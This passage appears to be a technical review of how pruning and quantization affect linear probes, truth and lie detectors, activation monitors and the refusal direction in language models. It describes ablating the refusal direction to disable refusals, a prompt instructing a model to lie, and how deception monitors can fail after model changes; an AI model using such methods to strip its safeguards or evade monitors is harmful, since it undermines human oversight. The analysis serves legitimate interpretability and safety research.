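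Later layers also transform the errors they receive. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives a worst-case bound in which each later layer multiplies an error by up to 1 + K, where K is the most that the layer's own computation can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 0.1, an error could grow up to 6.7-fold over 20 layers. Actual growth should usually be slower, because an error rarely points in the direction that every layer magnifies most.

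Zhou and colleagues measured the growth with the approximation

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ Gₗ Rₗ + Qₗ

where Rₗ is the squared length of the accumulated error divided by that of the activation, Qₗ is what layer l adds, and Gₗ is the factor by which the layer changes the error it receives. Suppose every layer adds Q = 0.001, which is a relative error of about 3%. After 20 layers the total is 9% if G is 0.9, 14% if G is 1 and 24% if G is 1.1.

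In Qwen3 models quantized to three bits, errors inherited from earlier layers outweighed new ones in the early, middle and late layers. The smaller models kept amplifying the inherited errors through the middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or slightly reduced. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) reports that when only one layer of a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model was quantized, the relative error stayed at about the same level through all the later layers.

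If directions behave like activations in general, compression should rotate them more in small models than in large ones. The two studies of steering vectors suggest the opposite, since cosines were higher in Makarov's small models than in Bhandari and Wade's larger ones. But the studies also used different concepts and prompts, so comparing them is a poor test of the effect of size.

### Massive activations and super weights

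A few activations are so large that even a small relative error in them could outweigh all the other activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that two dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reach values of about 2,600 and −1,500, while the median activation is 0.2. These large values occur only at the first token and at the first period or line break. Setting them to zero at one layer destroyed the model's ability to predict text. Setting them to their average values left its perplexity at 5.47, so they act as constants and seem to contain almost no information about the text. The outlier dimensions that LLM.int8() handles separately are different, because they have large values at many tokens.

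Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to individual weights in the MLPs, usually in early layers. Removing one of these weights from the original 7-billion-parameter Llama cut the massive activation by 75% and raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other large weights raised perplexity only to 6.08. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that five models collapsed when they removed the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and removing those had no measurable effect.

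Magnitude pruning will normally keep a super weight because it is large, and so will Wanda, which also takes into account the weight's large input. Quantization can still do harm through the neighboring weights. A super weight widens the spacing of the quantization grid for its whole block, and the large input then multiplies the errors in that block. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 0.020 of the total 0.067 rise in LLaMA-2 7B's loss to a single column of weights of this kind.

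Most of this damage should cancel out of a concept direction. A massive activation has nearly the same value in both classes, so an error in it shifts both class averages by about the same amount and mainly affects the threshold of a transferred probe.

The exception is a direction extracted at a token with a massive activation. In LLaMA-2 7B, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141 across texts. With 100 examples per class, the random error in that dimension of the difference of means is about 141 × √(2/100) = 20. If the other dimensions have standard deviations of around 0.5, their combined error is only about 4.5. Experimenters who read one-sentence statements at the final period may have this problem, because that period can be the first in the text. Makarov left out the first token of every comment. In one of his models, that token's activation had a median length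 of 4,146, compared with 14.4 for the other tokens.

One large coordinate can also make the cosine between two vectors misleading. Suppose both vectors have the value 10 in one dimension, and their remaining parts are perpendicular and each have length 3. Their cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92, even though their similarity comes entirely from that one dimension.

A small error might even switch a massive activation on or off. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input dimension of one MLP controls whether a token develops a massive activation. If compression pushed the value of that dimension across the threshold, the activations at that token would change abruptly. Losing massive activations might also make later layers more sensitive to other errors. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) observed in *Understanding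 the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that the rise of massive activations during training closely tracks a model's robustness to small changes in its token embeddings.

Some compression methods protect outliers to preserve accuracy. Bhandari and Wade ask whether this also protects steering directions but leave the question open.

### Calibration text without the concept

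GPTQ minimizes the output error on its calibration text, so it can leave large errors on combinations of inputs that rarely occur in that text. If the text contains little contrast between honesty and dishonesty, the honesty contrast d may be one of those combinations.

For example, suppose a layer has two weights, 0.34 and 0.24, which must be rounded to multiples of 0.1. In the calibration text, the layer's two inputs are always equal, but the concept raises one and lowers the other. GPTQ rounds the first weight down to 0.3 and adds the lost 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3.

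| | Weights | Output for calibration input (1, 1) | Output for concept contrast (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34, 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Plain rounding | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GPTQ | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

GPTQ reduces the calibration error from 0.08 to 0.02, but the concept no longer affects the output. In a real layer, the concept would rarely lose all its effect, because d spreads over many inputs and the layer has thousands of outputs.

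If this argument is right, the direction for a concept missing from the calibration text will rotate more than the direction for a well-represented one, and adding examples of the missing concept will reduce the rotation. The cosines from Makarov and from Bhandari and Wade are not evidence for or against this, because INT8 and NF4 use no calibration text. Zhou and colleagues recommend calibration text suited to the task because generic text may miss activations that matter for knowledge and reasoning. They infer this from their analysis rather than from a test. The most relevant evidence on a particular concept concerns refusal.

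### Classes that lie close together

The length of v is the denominator of r, so the same error rotates a short vector more than a long one. In a single linear layer, length makes no difference because Ed shrinks in proportion to d. Length matters for errors that vary from example to example, such as those from rounded inputs or from the nonlinear steps of earlier layers.

Suppose activations have length 100 and compression adds an independent random error of length 10 to each. With 100 examples per class, the error in the difference of means has a length of about 10 × √(2/100) = 1.4. If the original difference has length 20, its cosine with the compressed version is 0.998, but if it has length 3, the cosine is only 0.90. Using 2,000 examples per class would raise the cosine for the shorter vector to about 0.99. Averaging over more examples would not remove a bias that differs between the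 classes.

A vector can be short even when the concept changes each activation greatly, because differences for individual prompt pairs partly cancel in the average if they point in different directions. Braun found that on the datasets where steering worked worst, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the resulting vector. Vectors that are unreliable at full precision may therefore be the most vulnerable to compression.

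Transferred probes have a similar problem. If the threshold is midway between the two class averages, shifting every score by 0.7 moves one average across it when the averages are 1 apart, but not when they are 5 apart. Braun's comparison used uncompressed models, and neither Makarov nor Bhandari and Wade compared how much long and short concept vectors rotate.

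## Reading truth and falsehood in compressed models

In many full-precision models, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones. Two related studies from 2025, one on pruning and one on quantization, tested whether this still works after compression. Both used plain factual statements, such as "Galileo Galilei lived in Italy", so they tested whether activations reflect truth, not whether the model is honest.

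### Truth probes after pruning

In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 chat model. Their statements covered six topics: city locations, inventors' home countries, chemical symbols, animal classes, Spanish vocabulary and general science. Each topic had one set of affirmative statements and one with "not" inserted, making twelve datasets. They gave the model one statement at a time and saved the residual stream at the last token.

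To choose a layer, they measured how well each one separates true statements from false ones. For each of the d dimensions of the residual stream, they divided the variance between the two classes by the variance within them, and then averaged the ratios:

separability = (1/d) Σⱼ (variance between classes)ⱼ / (variance within classes)ⱼ

For example, if true statements average 0.2 in some dimension, false ones average 0, and each class has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio for that dimension is 0.1² / 1² = 0.01.

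Separability was highest in the unpruned model, changed little between 20% and 50% sparsity, and was much lower at 65%. It peaked around layers 10 to 15 at every sparsity, so Fu and colleagues placed their probes at layer 12. They trained new probes for each pruned model on five of the topics and tested them on the sixth. The table gives the percent accuracy of the logistic regression and difference-of-means probes.

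| Test statements | Logistic regression, original | Logistic regression, pruned | Difference of means, original | Difference of means, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 98.9 | 89.7 | 92.0 | 76.1 |
| Cities, negated | 99.4 | 72.2 | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| Inventors | 72.9 | 63.8 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Facts | 90.3 | 74.5 | 87.0 | 77.9 |
| Facts, negated | 76.7 | 67.3 | 74.6 | 70.5 |
| Average of all twelve datasets | 90.1 | 77.8 | 90.2 | 74.9 |

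Pruning half the weights lowered the average score by 12 points for logistic regression and 15 for the difference of means. The drops were somewhat smaller in two other models. With logistic regression, the average fell from 94% to 87% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and from 93% to 85% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Much of the accuracy loss came at moderate sparsity. In Llama-3.1, accuracy on negated cities fell from 99% to 73% at 40% sparsity and to 63% at 65%. The separability measure is a rough guide to such losses because it is calculated one dimension at a time. A ratio of 0.01 allows only 54% accuracy in a single dimension, but a probe that combines 1,000 such dimensions could reach 99.9% if their noise were independent. A change in how the noise is correlated across dimensions could therefore lower the probe's accuracy without affecting the measure.

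Despite the large drop on negated cities, pruning didn't always hurt negated statements more than affirmative ones. In the pruned Llama-2, logistic regression kept 97% accuracy on negated cities but fell to 84% on affirmative ones. The difference of means in Llama-3.1 also did much better on the negated set. A misplaced threshold could cause lopsided results like these if pruning shifted the scores of one kind of statement relative to the other. Fu and colleagues reported accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't distinguish misplaced thresholds from a real loss of information in their results.

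The design leaves two more explanations open. Every test topic was new to the probe, so a low score might mean only that the truth direction varies more between topics after pruning. A probe trained on some statements about cities might still do well on other statements about cities. Pruning may also have erased facts. If a model no longer encodes which country Bhopal is in, a probe can't detect whether a statement about Bhopal's location is true, even if the truth direction is intact. This is a serious possibility because the same pruning cut Llama-3.1's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 82.5% to 60.5%. Testing the probes only on facts that the pruned model still gets right would help determine whether lost facts explain the low scores.

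### Choosing which layers to prune

Wanda normally removes the same share of weights from every layer. To preserve the distinction between true and false statements, Fu and colleagues first tried removing fewer weights from layers where the two were more separable. Their rule, separability weighted layer-wise sparsity (SWL), kept each layer's sparsity within a narrow band around 50%. Probes on the resulting models performed slightly worse than probes on uniformly pruned models.

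To keep the overall sparsity at 50%, SWL had to remove more weights from the early and late layers. An existing method called OWL instead removes fewer weights from layers with many outliers, defined here as weights whose Wanda score is more than five times the layer's average. SWL kept far fewer weights than OWL in the first ten layers, and Fu and colleagues suspect that it removed important ones.

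This is plausible, because errors from every earlier layer reach a probe at layer 12, while later layers have no effect on its input. The weights that SWL spared in layers 13 to 19 therefore did not help this probe. A layer's high separability depends partly on the layers before it.

Fu and colleagues then combined the two rules in a method called TPLO (Truthful Pruning aligned by Layer-wise Outliers). It starts with SWL's allocation and replaces the values for the first ten layers with OWL's. It then shifts the values for all layers until the average sparsity is 50% again.

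The next table gives each method's average accuracy (%) over the twelve datasets, with calibration on ordinary web text. TTPD, a probe from earlier work on lie detection, models whether a statement is true separately from whether it contains a negation.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Logistic regression | Difference of means | TTPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 90.1 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Wanda, same sparsity in every layer | 77.8 | 74.9 | 85.6 |
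| SWL | 77.5 | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| OWL | 79.9 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| TPLO | 80.8 | 79.3 | 87.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 88% accuracy at 50% sparsity was measured with the TTPD probe. With TPLO pruning, this probe reached 88.7% when half of the calibration samples came from an expanded version of TruthfulQA. Uniform pruning with the same probe and text gave 85.6%, so TPLO recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost to uniform pruning. With logistic regression and web text, it recovered about a quarter. Much of this gain comes from OWL, which did almost as well alone. In Llama-2, OWL's best TTPD result was 88.9%, slightly better than TPLO's 88.5%.

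The calibration text made no consistent difference. Adding the TruthfulQA material raised the logistic-regression average from 77.8% to 78.4% under uniform pruning and lowered it from 80.8% to 80.2% under TPLO. Both changes are well within the standard deviations of about two points. This is only a weak test of the idea that compression does more damage to concepts missing from the calibration text. If two texts produce input activations of the same size, Wanda removes the same weights, even if only one of them contrasts truth with falsehood. GPTQ would be a fairer test.

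### Answers from quantized models

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) first tested how quantized models answer questions about truth. They asked seven chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to label statements from the same six topics, and pairs of claims joined with "and" or "or", as "True" or "False". Most of the 4-bit models used AWQ or GPTQ, and the 2-bit ones used AQLM, in some cases with further tuning. The table gives the accuracy in percent for three of the models.

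| Model and method | Bits | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 |
| AWQ | 4 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 |
| AQLM, one 16-bit codebook | 2 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 |
| AQLM, two 8-bit codebooks | 2 | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 16 | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 58.2 |
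| AWQ | 4 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 16 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 |
| AWQ | 4 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 |
| AQLM, one 16-bit codebook | 2 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 |

Four-bit quantization usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 18 points on "and" statements. The GPTQ version of the same model scored 93% on them, so the drop probably comes from that particular AWQ model rather than from 4-bit precision. "Or" statements are a poor test of compression in the smaller models, because even the original Llama-3.1-8B scored close to chance on them.

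The paper's text and table contradict each other about which 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B failed. According to the text, the version with one 16-bit codebook deteriorated, and using two 8-bit codebooks fixed the problem. The table shows the reverse. The version with two codebooks dropped to 49% on negated statements, while the version with one scored 92%. The table is more likely to be right, because a 7-billion-parameter Mistral with two 8-bit codebooks also fell to 53% on negated statements. A single 16-bit codebook should also fit the weights at least as well as two 8-bit ones, since its 65,536 entries could include every sum of one entry from each of two 256-entry codebooks.

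A score of 49% is no better than chance, but the same model judged 81% of the "and" statements correctly, which would be hard to do without knowing many of the underlying facts. It may have lost the ability to handle "not" rather than the facts. Larger models lost much less accuracy at two bits. The three chat models with 70 to 72 billion parameters lost at most 3.4 points on affirmative, negated and "and" statements.

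Both studies also tested Llama-3.1-8B on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which allows a rough comparison between pruning and quantization. The original model ranked the best answer first on 38.6% of questions. The share was 36.5% with AWQ, 31.9% and 30.6% with the two 2-bit versions, and 29.2% after pruning half the weights with Wanda. By this measure, 50% pruning did more harm than 2-bit quantization.

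### Probes on models told to lie

Fu and colleagues then tried putting eighteen different instructions before the statements, some honest, some neutral and some deceptive, such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." The deceptive ones often made the models answer falsely, and the results varied greatly with the wording. This happened at 16 bits as well as at 4 and 2, so it isn't evidence that quantization makes models more likely to lie.

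To see whether the activations still reflected the truth, Fu and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes at every layer of the original Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ version. The probes used activations at the last token before the model's answer and were again tested on a topic absent from their training data. Under one honest and three deceptive prompts, probe accuracy rose steeply from the early to the middle layers and stayed close to 100% in the upper ones. The results were nearly the same for both models. Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models can represent the truth internally while giving a false answer.

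The probes may partly have detected the answer the model was about to give, rather than whether the statement was true. A model that follows the instruction to lie will answer "False" to every true statement. If each prompt had its own probe, the probe could learn to reverse the model's upcoming answer. This would give nearly perfect accuracy under a prompt that made the model lie consistently, but would work less well under one that produced a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

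Scores near 100% also leave little room for a difference between the two models. The probes in the pruning study had a harder task, averaging only 90% even before pruning, so quantization may look harmless and pruning harmful partly because the tests differed. AWQ was the only quantization method in the layer-by-layer comparison. Probing the 2-bit Llama that failed on negated statements could have shown whether its activations still separated true negations from false ones.

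### Why a refitted probe can hide a moved direction

Both studies refitted their probes on each model, so they did not test whether the original probes would still work.

A refitted probe can succeed where the original fails because activations often contain the same information in more than one place. For example, truth might affect two dimensions, with true statements averaging +1 and false ones −1 in each. The noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first dimension and 0.7 in the second. A good probe gives the less noisy dimension more weight, about 4 compared with 2. Compression might then remove the difference between true and false statements in the first dimension but leave the noise.

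| Probe | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe on the original model | (4, 2) | 99% |
| Original probe on the compressed model | (4, 2) | 79% |
| Refitted probe on the compressed model | (0, 1) | 92% |

The refitted probe does not use the first dimension and loses only 7 points. The transferred probe still has most of its weight on a dimension that now contains only noise, and it loses 20. The cosine between the two probes is 0.45.

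Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested transferred probes directly, though not for truth. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal data, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained them on full-precision versions of Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), then applied them unchanged to modified copies of the models. Some copies were quantized, and others were trained further with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model.

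| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Share of tests with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ (Qwen only) | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (Qwen only) | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA on an NF4 model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

In 840 tests on quantized models, AUROC never fell below 0.70, Duan's cutoff for a usable probe. After LoRA training, it fell below 0.70 in about 14% of tests. The 840 tests come from only seven quantized models, each with four concepts, six layers and five versions of each probe, so they are weaker evidence than 840 independent tests would be. Some of these probes may also have needed a new threshold, which can't be determined from AUROC alone.

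The fine-tuned models show that a large gap between refitted and transferred probes can occur in practice. When Duan retrained the probes in 42 of these cases, they regained a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the concepts were still readable, but no longer along the old directions. Duan also repaired the old probes without retraining them, using only unlabeled prompts to fit a matrix that mapped the new activations back onto the original ones. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

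These results make it likely that a truth probe transferred to a quantized model would also work, at least at four bits or more. Duan did not test pruning, so the results are not evidence that a transferred probe would work on a pruned model. At 50% sparsity, the probes of Fu and colleagues lost 12 points even after refitting, and the original probes might have lost more.

### Hallucination and deception at four bits

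Later studies have used probes on quantized models for tasks closer to lie detection. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes on NF4 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to tell correct answers from false ones supplied by the benchmarks. At the best layer, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, 0.92 to 0.96 on claims checked against Wikipedia, and above 0.99 on two easier datasets.

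These figures are somewhat inflated, since Aiersilan reports the best of about 30 layers for each dataset and tested on only about 80 items at a time. There is also no 16-bit baseline to show whether quantization lowered them. The location of the best layers is more informative. For Llama-3.1 on the three natural-language datasets, they were layers 13 to 17, close to the range where Fu and colleagues found truth most separable in the original and pruned models. Compression doesn't seem to change this depth much.

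Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used 65,000 chat examples, each with a system prompt containing sensitive facts, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive reply. They trained a logistic-regression detector on the middle layer and used it during training to decide which replies needed an expensive, reliable check. Quantizing the model to four bits did not affect the detector's AUROC at 8 or 70 billion parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it also left the share of undetected deceptive replies after training unchanged within error bars.

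Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters, with 4-bit weights. With detectors set to catch 99% of deceptive replies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. This shows that a detector can be useful in a 4-bit model, but it again concerns refitted probes, because the training activations and the scored activations came from the same model. People or other models had written most of the replies in advance, so the detector usually read activations from a model processing someone else's lie.

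A change of subject between training and testing hurt these detectors more than quantization did. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on other data, including 612 simple true and false statements, and applied them to the chat replies. The mismatch substantially increased false alarms. A truth probe that works on statements about cities in a compressed model may therefore still fail as a lie detector, for reasons unrelated to compression.

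Probes for privacy violations give similar results. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy at different levels of quantization in all but the earliest layers, and 100% in the middle layers. Probes trained on the 7-billion-parameter base model were less accurate at most layers when applied to its instruction-tuned version, which agrees with Duan's results on fine-tuning.

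### Changes in individual verdicts

As with steering, equal averages can hide changes on individual examples. Two probes that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of statements, so the nearly identical curves for the original and AWQ models don't show how many classifications changed.

Some probe verdicts change even when the weights stay the same. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order when they process more inputs at once, which slightly changes the rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) and the number format, and measured the effect on sentiment and spam probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points. Over the whole study, differences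 in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because many changes canceled out.

Changing the batch size under bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, moved individual activations by a median of about 1% of their length. Makarov measured a 2–3% shift under INT8. That figure is for class averages, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that INT8 disturbs a probe's input only a few times as much as an ordinary change in how a server groups requests.

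Compression can also change the verdicts of probes that read a model's own output, because it can change the text the model generates even if the truth direction has not moved. In Khatri's bfloat16 tests, changing only the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth generated token in 25% of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with about 0.15% or less where it had stayed the same. Compression disturbs the activations more than a new batch size does, so it should alter the text more often. To isolate compression's effect on a lie detector, an experimenter has to give the original and compressed models the same text. In actual use, the detector would read whatever the compressed model writes.

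## The refusal direction in pruned and quantized models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in the residual stream controls this behavior. The direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Ablating it at every layer and token largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

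In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the refusal direction in compressed models. They found one in every model, but in most of the pruned models it seemed to be quite different from the original model's. They concluded that this shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does. Their data support the first finding much better than the conclusion.

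### Finding the direction again

Chhabra and Khalili compressed the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to half their size in several ways. They used LLM.int8() and AWQ to quantize the weights to 8 bits, although AWQ more often uses four, and they used magnitude pruning and Wanda to reach 50% sparsity. For Wanda, they tried two kinds of calibration text: general instructions without any safety-related prompts, and harmful requests followed by Llama-2's refusals. They left out magnitude pruning for Llama-3 because it reduced the model's ability too much.

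For each model, they calculated the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and at each token of the fixed text that separates a user's request from the model's reply. This gave more than a hundred candidate directions. They tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and chose the one whose ablation left the fewest refusals of harmful requests. The chosen direction also had to induce refusals when added, leave predictions for harmless requests nearly unchanged when ablated, and come from the first 80% of the layers.

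Ablating the chosen direction made the compressed models comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A refitted refusal vector can therefore still steer a model after pruning or quantization. The effects may look slightly stronger than they are because the direction was tested on the same requests used to choose it.

These tests show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but a model may have several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted refusal directions from eleven groups of prompts. Ablating the usual safety direction removed nearly all refusals of harmful requests, but models still declined 30% to 50% of the prompts in some categories unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. A selection procedure might therefore pick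 a different direction in a compressed model even though the original one still works.

### Comparing directions from different sites

The table gives the site and cosine for each compressed model. Token positions count back from the end of the prompt, so −1 is the last token.

| Model and compression | Layer, original → compressed | Token, original → compressed | Cosine with original direction |
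|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() | 14 → 14 | −1 → −1 | 0.996 |
| Llama-2, 8-bit AWQ | 14 → 14 | −1 → −1 | 0.996 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, general text | 14 → 14 | −1 → −5 | 0.539 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, refusal text | 14 → 12 | −1 → −5 | 0.351 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 14 → 12 | −1 → −5 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3, LLM.int8() | 12 → 12 | −5 → −5 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3, 8-bit AWQ | 12 → 12 | −5 → −5 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, general text | 12 → 12 | −5 → −5 | 0.902 |
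| Llama-3, Wanda, refusal text | 12 → 13 | −5 → −5 | 0.732 |

The paper lists the original token for the last model as −1, which is probably a misprint, since the other three Llama-3 rows list −5 for the same original model.

Chhabra and Khalili treat the low cosines as evidence that pruning drastically changed the refusal direction. But in four of the five pruned models, the direction was also taken from a different layer or token than in the unpruned model, and vectors from different layers or tokens can differ even without compression.

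For example, suppose the refusal directions at two sites in the original model have a cosine of 0.4. Pruning then rotates the direction at the second site by 18 degrees, which gives it a cosine of 0.95 with the original direction at that site. If the rotation is random, the original direction at the first site and the pruned direction at the second have a cosine of about 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Most of the difference between these two directions therefore existed before pruning. Comparing both sites within the original model, or extracting the pruned model's direction at the first site, could separate the effect of pruning from the effect of changing sites, but Chhabra and Khalili report neither comparison.

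The change of site seems to affect the cosine a great deal. In Llama-2, magnitude pruning and Wanda with refusal text both moved the selected site to layer 12 and token −5, and their cosines are nearly equal, at 0.337 and 0.351. If pruning damage had determined the cosine, two such different methods would probably have given more different results. The cosine is higher, at 0.539, in the Llama-2 model whose direction stayed at layer 14 and changed only its token.

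A direction at another token may also represent a different concept. *Minionese* summarizes work that found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate one for refusal in the text after it. A model can represent a request as harmful while failing to refuse it. Tokens −1 and −5 both come after the instruction, but −5 is closer to it, so its vectors may contain more information about harm and less about the coming refusal.

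The selected site might also move because several candidates were nearly tied. With 32 harmful requests, one changed response alters the refusal rate by three percentage points, which could change which of more than a hundred candidates is selected. Repeating the selection on the original model with new requests would show how often this happens. The site never moved in the quantized models, so the procedure is stable under small disturbances, at least when the prompts stay the same.

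Only Llama-3 pruned with general text allows a clean comparison between pruning and quantization. Its cosine of 0.902 implies a perpendicular change of 48%, compared with 11% to 14% in the two quantized Llama-3 models. Pruning rotated the direction more, but by 26 degrees rather than the 70 degrees that the lowest cosines suggest. However, the comparison matches the methods by size rather than by the error they cause. For Gaussian weights, 50% magnitude pruning causes an error about thirty times as large as 8-bit rounding.

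### Refusal direction and harmful compliance

Chhabra and Khalili then measured how often the pruned models complied with 100 harmful requests, when asked plainly and in three adversarial tests. The last column shows the average of the three adversarial rates.

| Model | Cosine with original direction | Compliance, plain requests | Compliance, adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 1 | 16% | 12% |
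| Wanda, refusal text | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, general text | 0.539 | 17% | 19% |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | 60% | 29% |
| Llama-3, original | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, refusal text | 0.732 | 1% | 6% |
| Wanda, general text | 0.902 | 4% | 12% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that a change in the refusal direction accompanies a loss of safety, but the individual models don't fit this well. Llama-2 pruned with refusal text is almost as safe as the original, though the cosine between their refusal directions is only 0.351. The magnitude-pruned model has nearly the same cosine and complies with 60% of plain requests. In both families, the Wanda-pruned model with the higher cosine is the less safe of the two. The table also contains no quantized models, so it can't show that they stay safe because they keep the direction.

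Part of the 60% may be incoherent text, because the study counted any reply without phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as compliance. The magnitude-pruned Llama-2 averaged 54% accuracy on five general tasks, compared with 60% or 61% for the Wanda models, so it may often fail to produce a sensible reply.

Comparing the two Wanda calibration sets tests whether compression does more damage to a concept that is missing from the calibration text. Including refusals lowered compliance in the adversarial tests from 19% to 13% in Llama-2 and from 12% to 6% in Llama-3. It also lowered average task accuracy by 1.7 points in Llama-2 and 0.3 in Llama-3. With only 100 requests, this evidence is only suggestive, but compliance fell in both models. These results concern refusal behavior, not the rotation of the direction. The cosines were lower with refusal text, but the selected direction had also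 moved to a different layer in those two models.

Similar compliance rates can also hide changes on individual requests, just as similar probe accuracies can hide changes on individual examples. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantization changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It cites another study in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, and uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. A compressed model may therefore change its behavior on borderline requests first.

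### Strengthening the original direction with AIRD

Chhabra and Khalili also proposed a repair for pruned models, called Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD). It takes the refusal direction r from the original model and edits the pruned model at the layer where r came from. In that layer, it changes the matrices through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream:

W (repaired) = W + α r rᵀW

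For an input x, the repaired matrix outputs Wx + α(r · Wx)r. AIRD thus enlarges the part of the output along r by a factor of 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper describes this as orthogonalizing the weights, but orthogonalizing would remove the part along r.

Chhabra and Khalili set α to 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. If r has length 1, the edit enlarges the refusal component by only 1% or 2%. But their formula uses the symbol for the vector before it is scaled to length 1, and if r is that unscaled vector, the effect depends on its length. For example, if r = (3, 4) and the layer's output Wx is (2, 1), r · Wx is 10. With α = 0.01, AIRD adds (0.3, 0.4) to the output, and the component along r grows from 2 to 2.5, an increase of 25%.

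AIRD differs from adding a steering vector, which pushes every input toward refusal by the same amount. If the layer writes a positive refusal component for harmful requests and a negative one for harmless requests, AIRD strengthens both. This may be why average accuracy on the five general-ability tasks changed by at most 0.7 points in any model. The edit takes less than ten seconds, but it makes many of the layer's pruned weights nonzero again.

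The paper reports the drop in compliance relative to each pruned model's rate before repair. For plain requests to Llama-2, compliance dropped by 41% after pruning with refusal text (from 17% to about 10%) and by 20% after magnitude pruning (from 60% to about 48%). The largest drop in the adversarial tests was also 41%, from 24% to about 14% in one test of Llama-2 pruned with general text. One of the twenty results got slightly worse and three didn't change. The gains on plain requests in Llama-3 are too small to interpret. One is an 18% reduction of a 1% rate, which is less than one response in 100.

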